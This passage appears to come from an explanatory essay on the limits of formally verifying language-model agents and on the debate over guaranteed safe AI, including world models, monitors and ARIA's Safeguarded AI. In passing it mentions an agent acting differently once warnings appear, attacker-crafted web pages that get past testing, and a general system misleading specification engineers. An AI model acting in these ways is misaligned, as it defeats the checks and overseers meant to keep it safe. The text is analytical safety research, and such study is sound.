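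The logs also come from an agent running without a monitor. The agent behaves differently once warnings appear in its prompt, but Wang and colleagues do not update the chain during use, so the chain no longer matches the agent's behavior. The same mismatch arises if the provider replaces the underlying language model.

### Why enumeration fails for open-ended agents

The complete state of a language-model agent includes all the text in its context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a context of 100,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰,⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. Nearly all of these are nonsense and never occur, and sensible conversations almost never repeat word for word. The chain therefore becomes a tree that never returns to an earlier state, as with recurrent networks. Agents that save notes or files carry this history from one task to the next, so the result of a check that starts with an empty memory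 may not apply to the hundredth task.

The environment is a harder obstacle than the context. A PRISM model of a taxi lists the possible next states and their probabilities, but nobody can do the same for what a web page might show or a customer might say next. An engineer can only model a limited part of the environment, such as the permissions of a program that deletes files, and treat the agent's requests as nondeterministic choices. A shield built on such a model can guarantee that the program deletes no file in a protected folder, but not that the agent's advice is sound.

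Sampling still works, because it needs only a test environment where the agent can run. The estimate applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. If an attacker writes the web page that the agent reads, even 300 million runs without a failure on ordinary pages put no upper limit on the risk, because the attacker will look for a page that the test left out.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

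Some researchers nevertheless want formal guarantees for general AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not. In the taxi example, these components are the PRISM program, the PCTL formula and Storm.

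Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued a year earlier, in *Provably Safe Systems*, that this is the only path to controlling AI that surpasses people. They reason that even a very capable system cannot do what is provably impossible. Proofs may be hard to find, but AI can find them, and a small program that people trust can check them.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. A guarantee that an AI system will not cause an epidemic, for example, would need a model of human biology and behaviour far more detailed than any that exists. Better proof search doesn't supply the missing knowledge and measurements that such a model needs.

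Harm is also hard to define precisely. In the blood-bank study, the label "empty" missed days on which patients went without platelets, even though the model had only a few variables and a clear purpose. A definition of harm for a general assistant would have to cover deception, bad advice and slow damage to institutions, and a very capable system might find harms that the definition left out.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is relative to the world model, but argue that the model does not have to be exact as long as it is cautious, allowing for everything that could happen and possibly more. A monitor can compare the model with events and switch to a simpler backup system when they disagree. The specification does not have to define all harm either, because a system with a limited task only has to meet the requirements of that task.

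These replies are convincing for a water tank or a power grid. For a general assistant, a cautious model has to allow for almost any human reaction to almost any message, so no message can be proved safe. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model can be cautious enough to be true and still precise enough to permit useful actions. That seems achievable for many machines, but nobody has shown it for open conversation.

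In a narrower version of the proposal, the general system designs a controller for a specific task, and only the controller has to pass the check. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the British research agency ARIA launched in 2024, took this approach. The check protects people from a faulty controller, but not from anything else the general system does, such as misleading the engineers who write the specification.

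Research on the components is still at an early stage in 2026. Delgrange calls it unsatisfactory to train a policy and verify it later, because the environment and the goals may change after the check. He wants agents to verify their own world models as they learn. But he says existing methods for verification during learning either assume an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, require fully known equations of motion, or fail on large problems.

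One method Delgrange hopes to extend is safe policy improvement. The agent keeps every world model that is consistent with its data and accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one under all of them. This works for small tasks with recorded data, but it needs a lot of it. Safe policy improvement theorems also exist for deep reinforcement learning, but he knows of no practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions.

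The narrower version already works on a small scale. Gross had language models write the weights of networks, and all 18 networks in the main comparison, across three PRISM environments, reached the best possible probability. The guarantee covers each network only in its PRISM model and doesn't extend to anything else the language models might write.
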